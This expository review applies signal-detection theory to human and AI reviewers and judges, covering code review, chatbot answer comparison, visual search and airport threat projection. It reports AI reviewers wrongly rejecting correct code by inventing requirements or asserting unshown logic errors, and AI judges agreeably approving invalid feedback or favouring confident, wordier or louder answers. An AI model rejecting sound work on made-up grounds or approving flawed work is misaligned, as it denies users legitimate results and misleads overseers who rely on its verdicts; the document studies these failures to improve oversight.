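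A threshold of 1.6 may be too lenient, depending on how a team weighs the two kinds of error. Shen and colleagues count about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests as wrong. At that base rate, the formula for the ideal threshold gives 1.6 for Opus at high effort if accepting a wrong patch is about 1.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. A team that considers it ten times as bad should want a stricter reviewer. The current reviewer would raise the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83% to 91%.

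Adding a second model helps less than one might hope, because the models tend to miss the same patches. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their successes had been independent, both models would have rejected about 14 of the same patches. They both rejected 22, so together they caught 34.

### AI reviewers that reject correct code

Other AI reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject correct code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five somewhat older models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct solution and a buggy one. The models saw one solution at a time and judged whether it met the written requirement, without running it. They rejected between 23% and 92% of the correct solutions, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the wording of the question. They also usually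 caught most of the bugs.

Asking for more detail made some models far stricter. On one set of 164 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain any objection, and 73% when it had to supply a corrected version too. The longest instructions eliminated the 4 wrongful approvals that occurred with the yes-or-no question, but added 77 wrongful rejections. Asking for a correction may lead the model to assume that the code has a defect.

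GPT-4o's results on those tasks with the plain question give a *d′* of 2.6 and a threshold of 0.64. Half of the solutions were buggy, so the ideal threshold is 1.3 if approving a buggy solution and rejecting a correct one are equally bad. GPT-4o therefore rejected solutions on too little evidence, the opposite of acceptance bias.

In nearly half of their explanations for wrongful rejections, the models claimed a logic error in the program, often without an example that would show it. In another 14%, they invented a requirement. In the Django study, by contrast, 216 of the 232 rejections included a concrete input with its result, or a command that the model had run. Being able to test suspicions probably helps reviewers drop false ones. But the two studies also used different models, instructions and kinds of defect, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed.

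An organisation that assumes its AI reviewer is too lenient and tells it to be more critical could therefore make its reviews worse. Testing the reviewer on code known to be sound and code known to be faulty would show whether it is too lenient or too strict.

### Two versions of one patch

In all of these code-review experiments, the reviewers judged one change at a time. None had to choose between a sound and a defective version of a patch, so the experiments did not test this form of the remedy. The closest result for people comes from the TiCoder experiment, in which programmers usually failed to find the correct program in a plain list.

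Since a forced choice has no threshold, it should in theory help strict reviewers too. The formula predicts that GPT-4o would pick the correct solution 97% of the time on the tasks above, whereas 86% of its verdicts are correct when it judges solutions one at a time. For Opus at high effort on the Django patches, the corresponding figures are 88% and 74%. Both predictions assume that the model compares the two versions properly.

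In *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) wrote ten pairs of research abstracts in which one was plainly better, for example because it reported an additional result. GPT-4 chose the worse abstract in six of them. One error came from grander language and another from a preference for positive findings. The model is long out of date and ten pairs are very few, but the result shows that comparing two options can draw a reviewer's attention to the wrong difference.

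Asking reviewers to choose between two flawed copies of code can also direct them to one planted defect while leaving another unnoticed. Suppose an organiser copied the code from the 2022 experiment and replaced MD5 with a secure algorithm in the copy. The two versions would differ only in how they protect passwords, so even a reviewer who had never heard of MD5's weakness would know which line to look up. But both versions would still leak user data through the error message, and comparing them would not reveal this. A reviewer who found the difference might well stop there and miss the leak, and the organiser would still record a correct answer.

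## Language-model answers: scoring one at a time or comparing pairs

Code reviewers rarely choose between two versions of a patch, but people and AI models compare millions of chatbot answers. AI companies use the results to train new models and rank existing ones. Researchers have also collected scores for single answers, sometimes from the same judges about the same answers, so there is more direct evidence for chatbot answers than for code review on whether choosing works better than judging one item at a time. Researchers call comparing two answers "pairwise judging" and scoring them separately "pointwise judging". Pointwise judging resembles yes/no review, but usually with more than two grades.

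### What a preference leaves out

A developer training a model to give better answers needs to know how good its current answers are, but people find it hard to score them. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) mentions a request for a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. Few readers could say whether the result deserves a five or a six out of seven, but most could pick the better of two poems.

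Developers then often train a reward model, which gives every answer a score *g*, to predict people's choices:

probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(*g*(A) − *g*(B))

Here σ(*d*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which rises from 0 to 1 as *d* increases. This is Thurstone's idea with a slightly different curve. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scores would fit the choices just as well if the developer added 10 to all of them. Since people compare answers to the same question, the developer could also add 10 to the scores of all answers to one question and subtract 5 from those of all answers to another.

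As with the two hospital rules, choosing one answer over the other doesn't show whether either is good enough. If a user asks how much of a medicine is safe and both models give a dangerous dose, an annotator (a person who judges answers for the developer) may choose the one that at least suggests calling a doctor. In the data, that choice looks the same as a choice between two safe answers.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an idea of how much information a judge loses by only choosing among answers to the same question. Its benchmark contains 5,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, with four serious answers to each. In the reference scores, 81% of the variation was between questions, because some questions got poor answers from every model. A choice can capture only the other 19%, which was between answers to the same question.

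Projects differ in what they let judges say besides naming a winner. *CARE* (2026) instructs an AI judge not to declare ties, even when the answers are very close. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) could answer that neither response was valid, but only when both had egregious problems. For *Command A* (2025), annotators scored each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect) before choosing between them, which preserves both the rating of each answer and the preference between them.

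Developers may also discard votes that name no winner. Bansal and colleagues removed "equal" votes before training their reward model on choices, because the model cannot learn from them. Such votes are common, making up 29.4% of a set of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, according to *TODO* (2024). According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), ties on that site are most frequent when the two models are about equally good, so discarding them makes the differences between models look clearer than they are.

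### "Both are bad"

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a question, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", which is a none-acceptable option. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters chose "both are bad" 17.1% of the time. A strict forced choice would have turned those roughly 216,000 votes into wins for one model or the other.

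Chen and colleagues represent a vote with a threshold. If the voter perceives the answers as having qualities *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ and requires at least *r*, then the vote is

"both are bad" if the larger of *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ is below *r*

and otherwise goes to the better answer. Here *r* is the voter's criterion, and it seems to have moved. For a given pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs drew enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose for every one of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

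The choices between the answers were much steadier. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that named a winner, with no upward or downward trend. During the same months the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. (The stronger model's share had fallen during the first months of the data, from May 2023, but there were few votes then.)

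Voters seem to have become harder to please. The rise also appeared in individual voters' records over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that better models raised everyone's expectations. Across the whole site, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though a typical model from the last month would be expected to win 78% of comparisons with a typical one from the first.

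Harder questions could produce the same pattern. Controlling for language, topic and several ratings of difficulty hardly changed the result, but the researchers' data did not include the text of the questions. Voters may also have learned to spot more faults, which would mean they became more sensitive rather than adopted a stricter criterion. No one established which answers were unacceptable, so we cannot tell whether voters were too lenient at the start or too strict at the end.

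Such drift can be corrected if some of the items stay the same. Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how harsh voters were each month. When they subtracted this estimate from the votes on a given model, the average monthly rise fell from 1.40 points to 0.19. An organisation could do something similar by giving its reviewers the same few policies every few months.

### Scores and choices from people

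If people scored and compared consistently, the answer with the higher score would also win the comparison. Bansal and colleagues checked this with 500 pairs of answers judged by people and 42,000 judged by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now long out of date. They report that the two methods disagreed about 60% of the time. Their counts show that most of these disagreements were not reversals:

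| Scores and choice | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both call the answers equal | 13% | 28% |
| Both favour the same answer | 27% | 14% |
| One names a winner, the other a tie | 45% | 49% |
| They favour opposite answers | 14% | 9% |

When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed in 34% of cases for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Some of this disagreement arose because people paid attention to different things under each method. In one example, annotators who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down.

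Much of it was probably noise, however. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's choices matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, even with half credit when only one side said "equal". People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their choices three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had originally found one answer much better and 59% where they had found it slightly better.

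Scores can be just as unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator gave the same answer a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer was a neutral response to a question about whether Kanye is a good role model.

Judges differ less when they choose between options than when they score them one at a time. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgement, one annotator's scores averaged 2.30 out of 5 and another's averaged 3.65. One annotator gave the lowest or highest mark 10% of the time, while another did so 81% of the time. People's rankings were closer to the group's when they compared pairs (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87). The improvement is modest, and it shows only that people agreed more, since matters of taste have no correct answer to check against.

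### AI judges that approve too readily

Research on AI judges, language models that evaluate the output of other models, offers better tests because researchers can use tasks with known errors. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had AI models write feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Human experts marked every piece of feedback from six of these models as valid or invalid. About 7.5% was invalid because it gave wrong advice or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

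Fourteen models then classified the feedback as valid or invalid. Most recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues call this pattern agreeableness. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would be right 90.7% of the time, which is worse than the 92.5% it would get by approving everything.

With those rates, the formulas for sensitivity and criterion give

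*d′* = *z*(0.25) − *z*(0.04) = −0.67 + 1.75 = 1.08, with a threshold of 1.75

The strictest validator, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback. These rates give a *d′* of 1.07 and a threshold of 0.99. It was no better than the other validators at telling valid feedback from invalid.

With only 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the agreeable judges' threshold of 1.75 is too lenient only if approving invalid feedback is more than about three times as bad as rejecting valid feedback. If both errors are equally bad, the ideal threshold for a judge with this sensitivity is about 2.9, so the judge should approve even more. Approving invalid feedback may well be more than three times as bad when the feedback is for a beginner, who could spend an hour looking for a mistake that doesn't exist. But the judges' poor sensitivity is the larger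 problem, and a stricter threshold wouldn't fix it.

In theory, choosing should help a judge like this. Given one valid and one invalid piece of feedback, it should pick the valid one 78% of the time, whereas if it judged the two separately, an average of 61% of its verdicts would be right. Jain and colleagues tried combining the validators' votes instead of testing this. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever four of the fourteen validators objected caught 30.9% and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback.

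If the fourteen models had erred independently at the typical rates, four or more would have objected to about 48% of the invalid feedback and almost none of the valid feedback. They evidently missed many of the same faults, as the AI code reviewers did. All fourteen date from 2025 or earlier, but even the much newer models that reviewed the Django patches accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones.

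Agreeable judges also make bad models look nearly as good as good ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for this. Let θ be the true share of acceptable outputs, *q*₁ the share of acceptable outputs that the judge approves, and *q*₀ the share of unacceptable ones that it rejects. Then

share approved = θ*q*₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*₀)

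With rates of 96% and 25%, a model whose feedback is 90% valid gets an approval rate of 94%, and a model whose feedback is only 60% valid gets 88%. Solving for θ recovers the true share:

θ = (share approved + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

In this case the denominator is 0.21, so any error in the approval rate becomes nearly five times as large. People also have to label outputs, including enough bad ones, to measure the judge's own error rates. In an example with a better judge (90% and 70%), Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled outputs to estimate θ to within about five percentage points. That is a lot of work, but it lets them estimate how many outputs are acceptable, which comparisons alone can't do.

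### What comparing recovers

AI judges often give different answers the same score. When Landesberg asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to score answers from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 different values. These ties matter when a developer generates several answers to a question and shows the user the one that scores highest. Suppose the true qualities of four answers are 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gets an average quality of 0.74.

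Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement a judge achieves, and called this recovery. It is 0% if the judge's picks are no better than random ones and 100% if it always picks the best answer. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers in both ways:

| | Scoring separately | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when it named a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct overall, with ties counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
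| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the gain came from breaking ties. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given both answers the same score although the reference scores favoured one of them. When it compared these answers, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy. GPT-5 could therefore tell many of these answers apart even though it had scored them equally. Breaking ties is a different benefit from removing leniency, because a judge with a perfectly placed threshold could still give the same score to answers of different quality.

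The sample included 500 pairs in which one answer came from a model told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 got nearly all of these right, which inflates the results. If we assume it got them all right under both methods and remove them, overall accuracy falls to about 57% for scoring and 79% for comparing, so comparing is still more accurate. Removing them may affect recovery more, since recovery gives more weight to pairs in which one answer is far better.

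In a separate analysis of the scores, Landesberg found that adding comparisons with the unhelpful answers raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart. Known-bad options that are easy to spot, like the date pattern that accepted 99/99/9999, would inflate human reviewers' scores in the same way.

The case for comparing is also weaker with four candidates, where comparing every pair takes six comparisons. In an exploratory analysis with many of the comparisons missing, comparing raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But when Landesberg ran all six comparisons, scoring did better. With the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as judge, recovery was 26.2% for scoring and 12.3% for comparing, over 100 questions. With GPT-5, it was 79.8% for scoring and 68.6% for comparing, over 40 questions. Comparing also used at least twice as much text.

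These tests were small, and GPT-5's scores had a recovery of only 21.0% in the main benchmark, so the 40 questions are very unlikely to have been typical. Combining comparisons can also produce contradictions, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent orderings in 7.6% of cases with a large open model and 10.8% with a small one.

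Many ties can be broken without comparing answers. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and normally only the most likely one appears. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, instead averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability. If a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, that answer scores 7.4. An answer with an 80% chance of a 7 and a 20% chance of an 8 scores 7.2. Using only the most likely score, both would get a 7.

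On a standard set of 2,985 pairs of answers, averaging raised the accuracy of GPT-4o's scores from 84.0% to 88.0%. GPT-4o reached 90.5% when it compared the two answers, so averaging closed more than half of the gap. The small model Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% with averaged scores, but at most 74.2% when asked which answer it preferred. Wang and colleagues suspect that a judge must be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers.

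### Irrelevant differences

Comparing answers also makes irrelevant differences easier to notice. Tripathi and colleagues took pairs of answers, found out which one an AI judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, elaborate or flattering. The rewrite was supposed to keep the factual content the same, including any mistakes. On average across four open models, the judge switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it compared the two directly, but in only about 9% when it scored them one at a time.

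This doesn't prove that comparing was less accurate, because these questions had no official right answer, and a clearer style might be a real improvement. A second test avoided this problem by asking only whether an answer obeyed formatting instructions that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers obeyed every instruction, the judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them, although the instructions allowed ties.

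In another version, one answer followed all three instructions and the other broke some of them. The judges usually recognised the better answer, whether they scored answers one at a time or compared them in pairs. When the worse answer sounded more confident, the judges' accuracy at comparing fell sharply if that answer had broken only one or two instructions, but the accuracy of their scores barely changed.

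AI judges of recorded speech make similar mistakes. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played them two copies of the same recording, one 6 decibels louder. All five judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder copy, on average 58% of the time with ties split evenly. One of the five had given both copies identical scores.

People also favoured the louder copy, by 61% to 39%, so this weakness isn't unique to AI. But when two sentences had the same meaning, the AI judges chose the wordier one 71% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The wordier sentences had no consistent advantage when the judges scored each recording separately.

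*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined how language models judge two answers that are about equally good. Two small OpenAI models compared pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, and also scored each answer 50 times. The two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet the judges often named a winner. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's usual choice for that question. The verdict never changed for about a third of the questions, but for another 28% of them, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the usual choice.

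A verdict can still be meaningful when the scores are close, since Landesberg's judge was usually right about answers it had scored equally. Repeating the comparison helps to tell a preference from a guess. In Yagubyan's data, it took 11 repetitions on average for the majority verdict to match the verdict from all 50 with 95% probability. However, repetition can't correct a consistent mistake, such as always preferring the more confident answer.

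### When comparing helps

The studies for and against comparing fit together if we separate what makes one answer look better than another. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is

impression = *q* + *wf* + *c*

where *q* is its quality, *f* is an irrelevant feature such as a confident tone, *w* is the weight the judge gives that feature, and *c* is anything that affects both answers equally. A score rounds this impression to one of a limited number of values. A comparison between answers A and B depends on

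(*q*ₐ − *q*ᵦ) + *w*(*f*ₐ − *f*ᵦ)

Comparing two answers cancels *c*, the part their scores share. *c* could be the judge's severity or the language of the answers. Cancelling severity explains why annotators agree more when they compare. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that AI judges' scores shifted considerably from one language to another, while their choices stayed accurate. One judge picked the better chat answer 93% of the time in English, 91% in Russian and 94% in Italian.

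Suppose A has a quality of 7.3 and B has 7.0. Rounded to whole numbers, both score 7, but a judge comparing them directly correctly prefers A. If B's confident tone adds 0.4 to the judge's impression of it, both still score 7, but the judge comparing them now prefers B. Rounding therefore hides misleading differences as well as real ones. In most of Landesberg's pairs one answer was better, so breaking ties helped. Tripathi and colleagues made answers that were equally good and differed only in style, so every broken tie was a mistake.

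Rounding can't be the whole explanation, though. When one answer broke a formatting instruction, the judges' scores were fine-grained enough to show it, but a confident tone still misled the same judges when they compared the answers. They must have given tone more weight when comparing. *The Comparative Trap (2024)* proposes having the judge analyse each answer separately before it chooses, much as the annotators for *Command A* scored both answers first.

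This is mostly encouraging for review with planted defects. An organiser who plants a defect in a copy of a policy can keep the length, tone and layout the same, so that *f*ₐ − *f*ᵦ is close to zero and the defect is the main difference between the versions. By contrast, drafts from different AI models will differ in many ways, and a reviewer may well pick the most fluent one.

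## Visual search: picking the closest match instead of answering yes or no

Before reviewers can choose between two versions of a policy, somebody has to write the second one. Research on visual search suggests a way to make reviewers choose when there is only one version. In these experiments, people look for a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a knife in an X-ray image of a bag, and normally say whether it is present. The experimenter can instead ask them to choose the item in the display that looks most like the target. Similarly, an organisation could ask a manager to point to the weakest clause of a policy.

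### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner varied how often the target appeared in a visual search. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect ("prevalence" means the base rate). *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) lists road hazards, baggage images and mammograms among the searches where researchers have since found it.

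For a reviewer, the target is a defect, answering "absent" means approving, and a miss means approving something defective. The effect may partly explain why people in the permission-prompt studies caught more faults where faults were common.

Missing more defects when they are rare isn't necessarily a mistake, since even an ideal reviewer does it. Suppose the searchers in the 2005 experiment had the ideal threshold when half the displays contained a target. Their 7% miss rate would then imply a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 3. With targets in 1% of displays, an ideal searcher with that sensitivity would miss about 53% of them, if a false alarm is as bad as a miss. The real searchers missed only 30%, though that may still be too many when the target is a weapon or a tumour.

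People miss more targets when targets are rare, mainly because they answer "absent" more readily. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people found 58% of the targets when half of the displays had one and 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarms fell from 2% to 0.4%. Sensitivity (*d′*) calculated from these rates is 2.3 at the higher prevalence and 2.4 at the lower, while the criterion for answering "present" rises from 2.1 to 2.7.

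*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, searchers' criteria moved towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while the change in sensitivity was small and not significant. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average, but it is unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

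A leading model of visual search, which Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010, has two thresholds. One sets how much evidence the searcher needs to call an item the target. The other sets when the searcher stops looking at more items and answers "absent". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an item the target, as a lenient reviewer does before objecting. They also give up sooner, like a reviewer who stops reading.

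There are other explanations for why people miss rare targets. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff suggested that people often see the target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit, and found few misses when people could correct their last answer. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that in harder searches people still missed many rare targets, even when they could correct themselves. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes most of the misses to wandering attention. Its participants also answered faster overall when targets were rare.

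### Feedback makes the effect larger

In many of these experiments, people learned after every display whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards "absent" was considerably larger with such feedback than without it. When nearly every display has no target, the feedback keeps confirming that "absent" was correct. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, had people look for hazards in road videos. With feedback after every video, people missed even the most dangerous hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare. Without feedback, the effect of rarity was not significant.

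People who get no feedback may even become stricter as targets become rarer. In 2018, Levari and colleagues had people sort items into categories one at a time. When one category became rare, people began to include items in it that they would previously have left out. Something similar may have happened to the voters on Chatbot Arena, who became harder to please as the models improved.

A reviewer who approves a policy rarely learns the same day whether the decision was right. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the effect in applied searches, and the same probably applies to review. A reviewer may still get a kind of feedback if colleagues complain about every needless rejection and nobody notices a mistaken approval for months.

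### Asking for the closest match

*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. People either searched in the usual way or named the item most similar to the target, choosing one on every trial whether or not the display contained a target. Taylor and colleagues call the second method similarity search, and it required no training.

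People given the usual instructions missed a disproportionate share of the rare targets, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. The researchers found no such effect in any of the three experiments when people did a similarity search on the same displays. The reduction was large, though experiments of this size could have missed a small remaining effect.

We can extend the model from the first section to see why. Suppose a display contains 12 items. Each makes an impression *x*, which has a mean of *d′* for a target and 0 for anything else. In an ordinary search, the person answers "present" if any item's *x* is above the threshold *k*. In a similarity search, the person picks the item with the largest *x*. The target wins if the other 11 items all fall below it, so

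share of targets picked = ∫ φ(*x* − *d′*) Φ(*x*)¹¹ d*x*

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. As with a choice between two items, there is no *k* in the formula, and the base rate doesn't appear either. With a *d′* of 3, the searcher picks the target 89% of the time, however rare targets are. In an ordinary search, the same person would detect 88% of targets with a threshold of 2 but only 51% with a threshold of 3.

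The model assumes people look at all 12 items. Similarity search may encourage this, because people can't finish by deciding there is nothing to find. But someone in a hurry could still pick the first item that looks a little like a target.

Similarity search also makes success easier. A person who picks the target gets credit even if they don't believe it is one, and when the display has no target, their pick doesn't count as a false alarm. A low miss rate therefore doesn't mean that the searcher would have stopped the bag or rejected the policy.

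### Deciding whether the pick is a target

Even if an airport screener picks the most knife-like object in every bag, someone still has to decide whether it is a knife. Gillies and Kosovicheva (2025), in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, tested what happens when searchers have to make that decision too.

Participants searched for a T among shapes that were nearly Ts. Some only had to click on the "most T-like object", while others also had to say whether the object they had chosen was a true T. Similarity search reduced the low-prevalence effect in some circumstances. But the effect appeared in the yes-or-no answers, where participants were less likely to call a true T a T when true Ts were rare.

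The second experiment used road videos. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe had already found, in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* (2022), that people often miss rare hazards in such videos. Participants clicked on the "most hazardous location" and then said whether they would need to respond to that hazard. They located rare hazards as well as common ones but were less likely to say that they would need to respond to the rare ones, so the error was in the yes-or-no judgment.

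The same model predicts this. Suppose the searcher picks the item with the largest *x* and then calls it a target only if its *x* is above *k*. With 12 items and a *d′* of 3, the results are:

| Threshold *k* | Ordinary search: targets detected | Similarity search: targets picked | Two steps: targets picked and confirmed | False alarms, ordinary search or two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 89% | 81% | 24% |
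| 2.5 | 71% | 89% | 68% | 7% |
| 3.0 | 51% | 89% | 50% | 2% |

The pick is equally good in every row, but the confirmed detections fall as the threshold rises, just as they do in ordinary search. (Ordinary search does slightly better because the searcher sometimes answers "present" after mistaking another item for the target, and still counts as right.)

The base rate matters again at the second step because similarity search produces a pick from every display, including those without a target. If one display in twenty contains a target, at least nineteen of every twenty picks are not targets. The right answer to "is this really a target?" is therefore almost always "no", and people can learn to expect that answer just as they learn to expect "absent".

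The model may underestimate the two-step method because it doesn't account for searchers who give up early. If having to name an item makes people search longer, they will look at some targets they would otherwise have missed. Longer searches could explain why similarity search helped at the first step in these experiments, but they wouldn't help with targets that people find and then dismiss.

### Taking away the "absent" answer

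Another way to stop people from answering "absent" too readily is to remove that answer without asking them to pick the closest match. In two experiments with 40 students each, half the students pressed one key if they found a T among slightly crooked Ls and another key if they didn't. The other half pressed a key only when they found the T, and otherwise waited for the display to disappear. The students got no feedback but knew whether targets would be common or rare.

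| Experiment and task | Missed when 50% of displays had a target | Missed when 5% did |
|---|---|---|
| First, "present" and "absent" keys | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| First, "present" key only | 15.2% | 24.8% |
| Second, "present" and "absent" keys | 15.5% | 30.7% |
| Second, "present" key only | 3.3% | 11.5% |

In the first experiment, the gap in miss rates between rare and common targets was smaller for students with one key, but about half of that difference arose because they missed more common targets. They also missed fewer rare ones, but not by a statistically significant amount. Their displays disappeared after two to three seconds, which was probably too soon. In the second experiment, the researchers matched the display time to each student's pace, and the students with one key missed far fewer rare targets. They also didn't get worse over time, whereas the students with two keys missed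 24% of the rare targets in the first half of the session and 37% in the second.

This looks promising, but the effect remained. If sensitivity stayed constant, the rise from 3.3% to 11.5% corresponds to a threshold shift of about 0.6, and the rise from 15.5% to 30.7% corresponds to a shift of about 0.5. The students with one key were better searchers overall, but rarity seems to have shifted their threshold at least as much as it did for the other students. They also spent 57 minutes on the displays with rare targets, while the other students spent 37, so the extra time may have helped more than having only one key.

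Copying this design in a review system would be dangerous. A coding agent's prompt without an "approve" button would have to run the command unless the user objected within a certain time, so a user who had stepped away would approve every command. This couldn't happen with the students, because they had to press a key to start each display. Adding a minimum viewing time to an ordinary yes/no prompt would be safer, although people might just wait it out.

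### Pointing to the weakest clause

No published experiment seems to have tested similarity search on policies or code, so its value for review is an inference. Asking "Is this policy sound?" is like asking whether a target is present, while asking "Which clause is most likely to let in the wrong person?" is like asking which item most resembles the target. After forty good drafts, the hospital's manager can answer the first question without reading the forty-first. The second question has no standard answer, so the manager has at least some reason to read the rule and may well point to the "or".

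The hospital still has to decide whether to adopt the rule. If the manager points to the "or" and then has to say whether it is a real fault, they may remember forty good drafts and answer "probably not". The benefit of asking the first question could then be lost.

Passing the chosen clause to another person wouldn't remove this problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 policies are defective and managers point to the faulty clause 89% of the time, the figure from the model. The second person receives 1,000 clauses, of which about 9 (0.9%) are faulty, and so has as much reason to expect no fault as the managers did. But one clause takes less time to examine than a whole policy, so the second person may look more carefully.

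Replacing the second question with a task might help. The task could require the manager to name someone the chosen clause would let in by mistake, or require the drafter to show that no such person exists. Once someone has thought of the cook on the lunch shift, the fault is hard to dismiss. The task would also take time for every sound policy, and the manager would still need to judge whether each case mattered.

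Policies also differ from the displays in these experiments. A searcher knows what a T looks like, but a manager may not know clearly what fault to look for. Some faults, such as a missing clause about staff whose access the hospital has suspended, have no location. Others arise from the combination of two clauses that are each sensible on their own. A manager who has to point to something may also choose a clumsy but harmless sentence.

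The two-step method may be more useful for finding out why reviewers approve defective work. If reviewers point to a planted defect and then approve the policy, they noticed something but applied a lenient criterion. If they point elsewhere, they either didn't read the policy properly or couldn't recognise the fault. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts couldn't separate these explanations. Asking the testers which of their last ten commands was the most dangerous, before telling them that one was dangerous, would have given a better idea of how many had noticed it.

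However, similarity search does not raise the low base rate of targets at the final decision. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) instead added displays with known targets, so that people had more targets to find.

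## Airport and medical screening: planting known targets among real cases

Airports have been adding known targets to real searches for years. A system called threat image projection merges a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener doesn't know which images the system has altered. A screener who reports the weapon learns at once that it was fake.

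According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, airports use planted threats so that screeners see threats more often than they would in real passengers' bags and get feedback the job otherwise rarely provides. Airports also learn what share of the planted threats each screener detects. Many countries require threat image projection, and under EU rules a screener who detects too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

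The proposed remedy combines planted defects with a choice between candidates, and airport screening uses only the planted defects. The screener still answers yes or no about one bag at a time and can stop every bag, so no "none acceptable" option is needed. But each answer still depends on the screener's threshold for stopping a bag, so planting targets can help only by moving that threshold or by making weapons easier to find.

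It is hard to tell whether the system helps screeners find real weapons. Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports with the system had higher detection rates than airports without it, but those airports may differ in other ways. Most performance data are also secret. Laboratory experiments provide clearer evidence.

### Fifty extra targets

In the first of Becker and colleagues' four experiments, 102 students looked for a T among slightly crooked Ls. Each student searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In another part of the session, they searched 250 more displays of the same kind, plus 50 that gave feedback. After the student answered each of these 50, a red circle marked the T, if there was one, and the student had three seconds to look at it.

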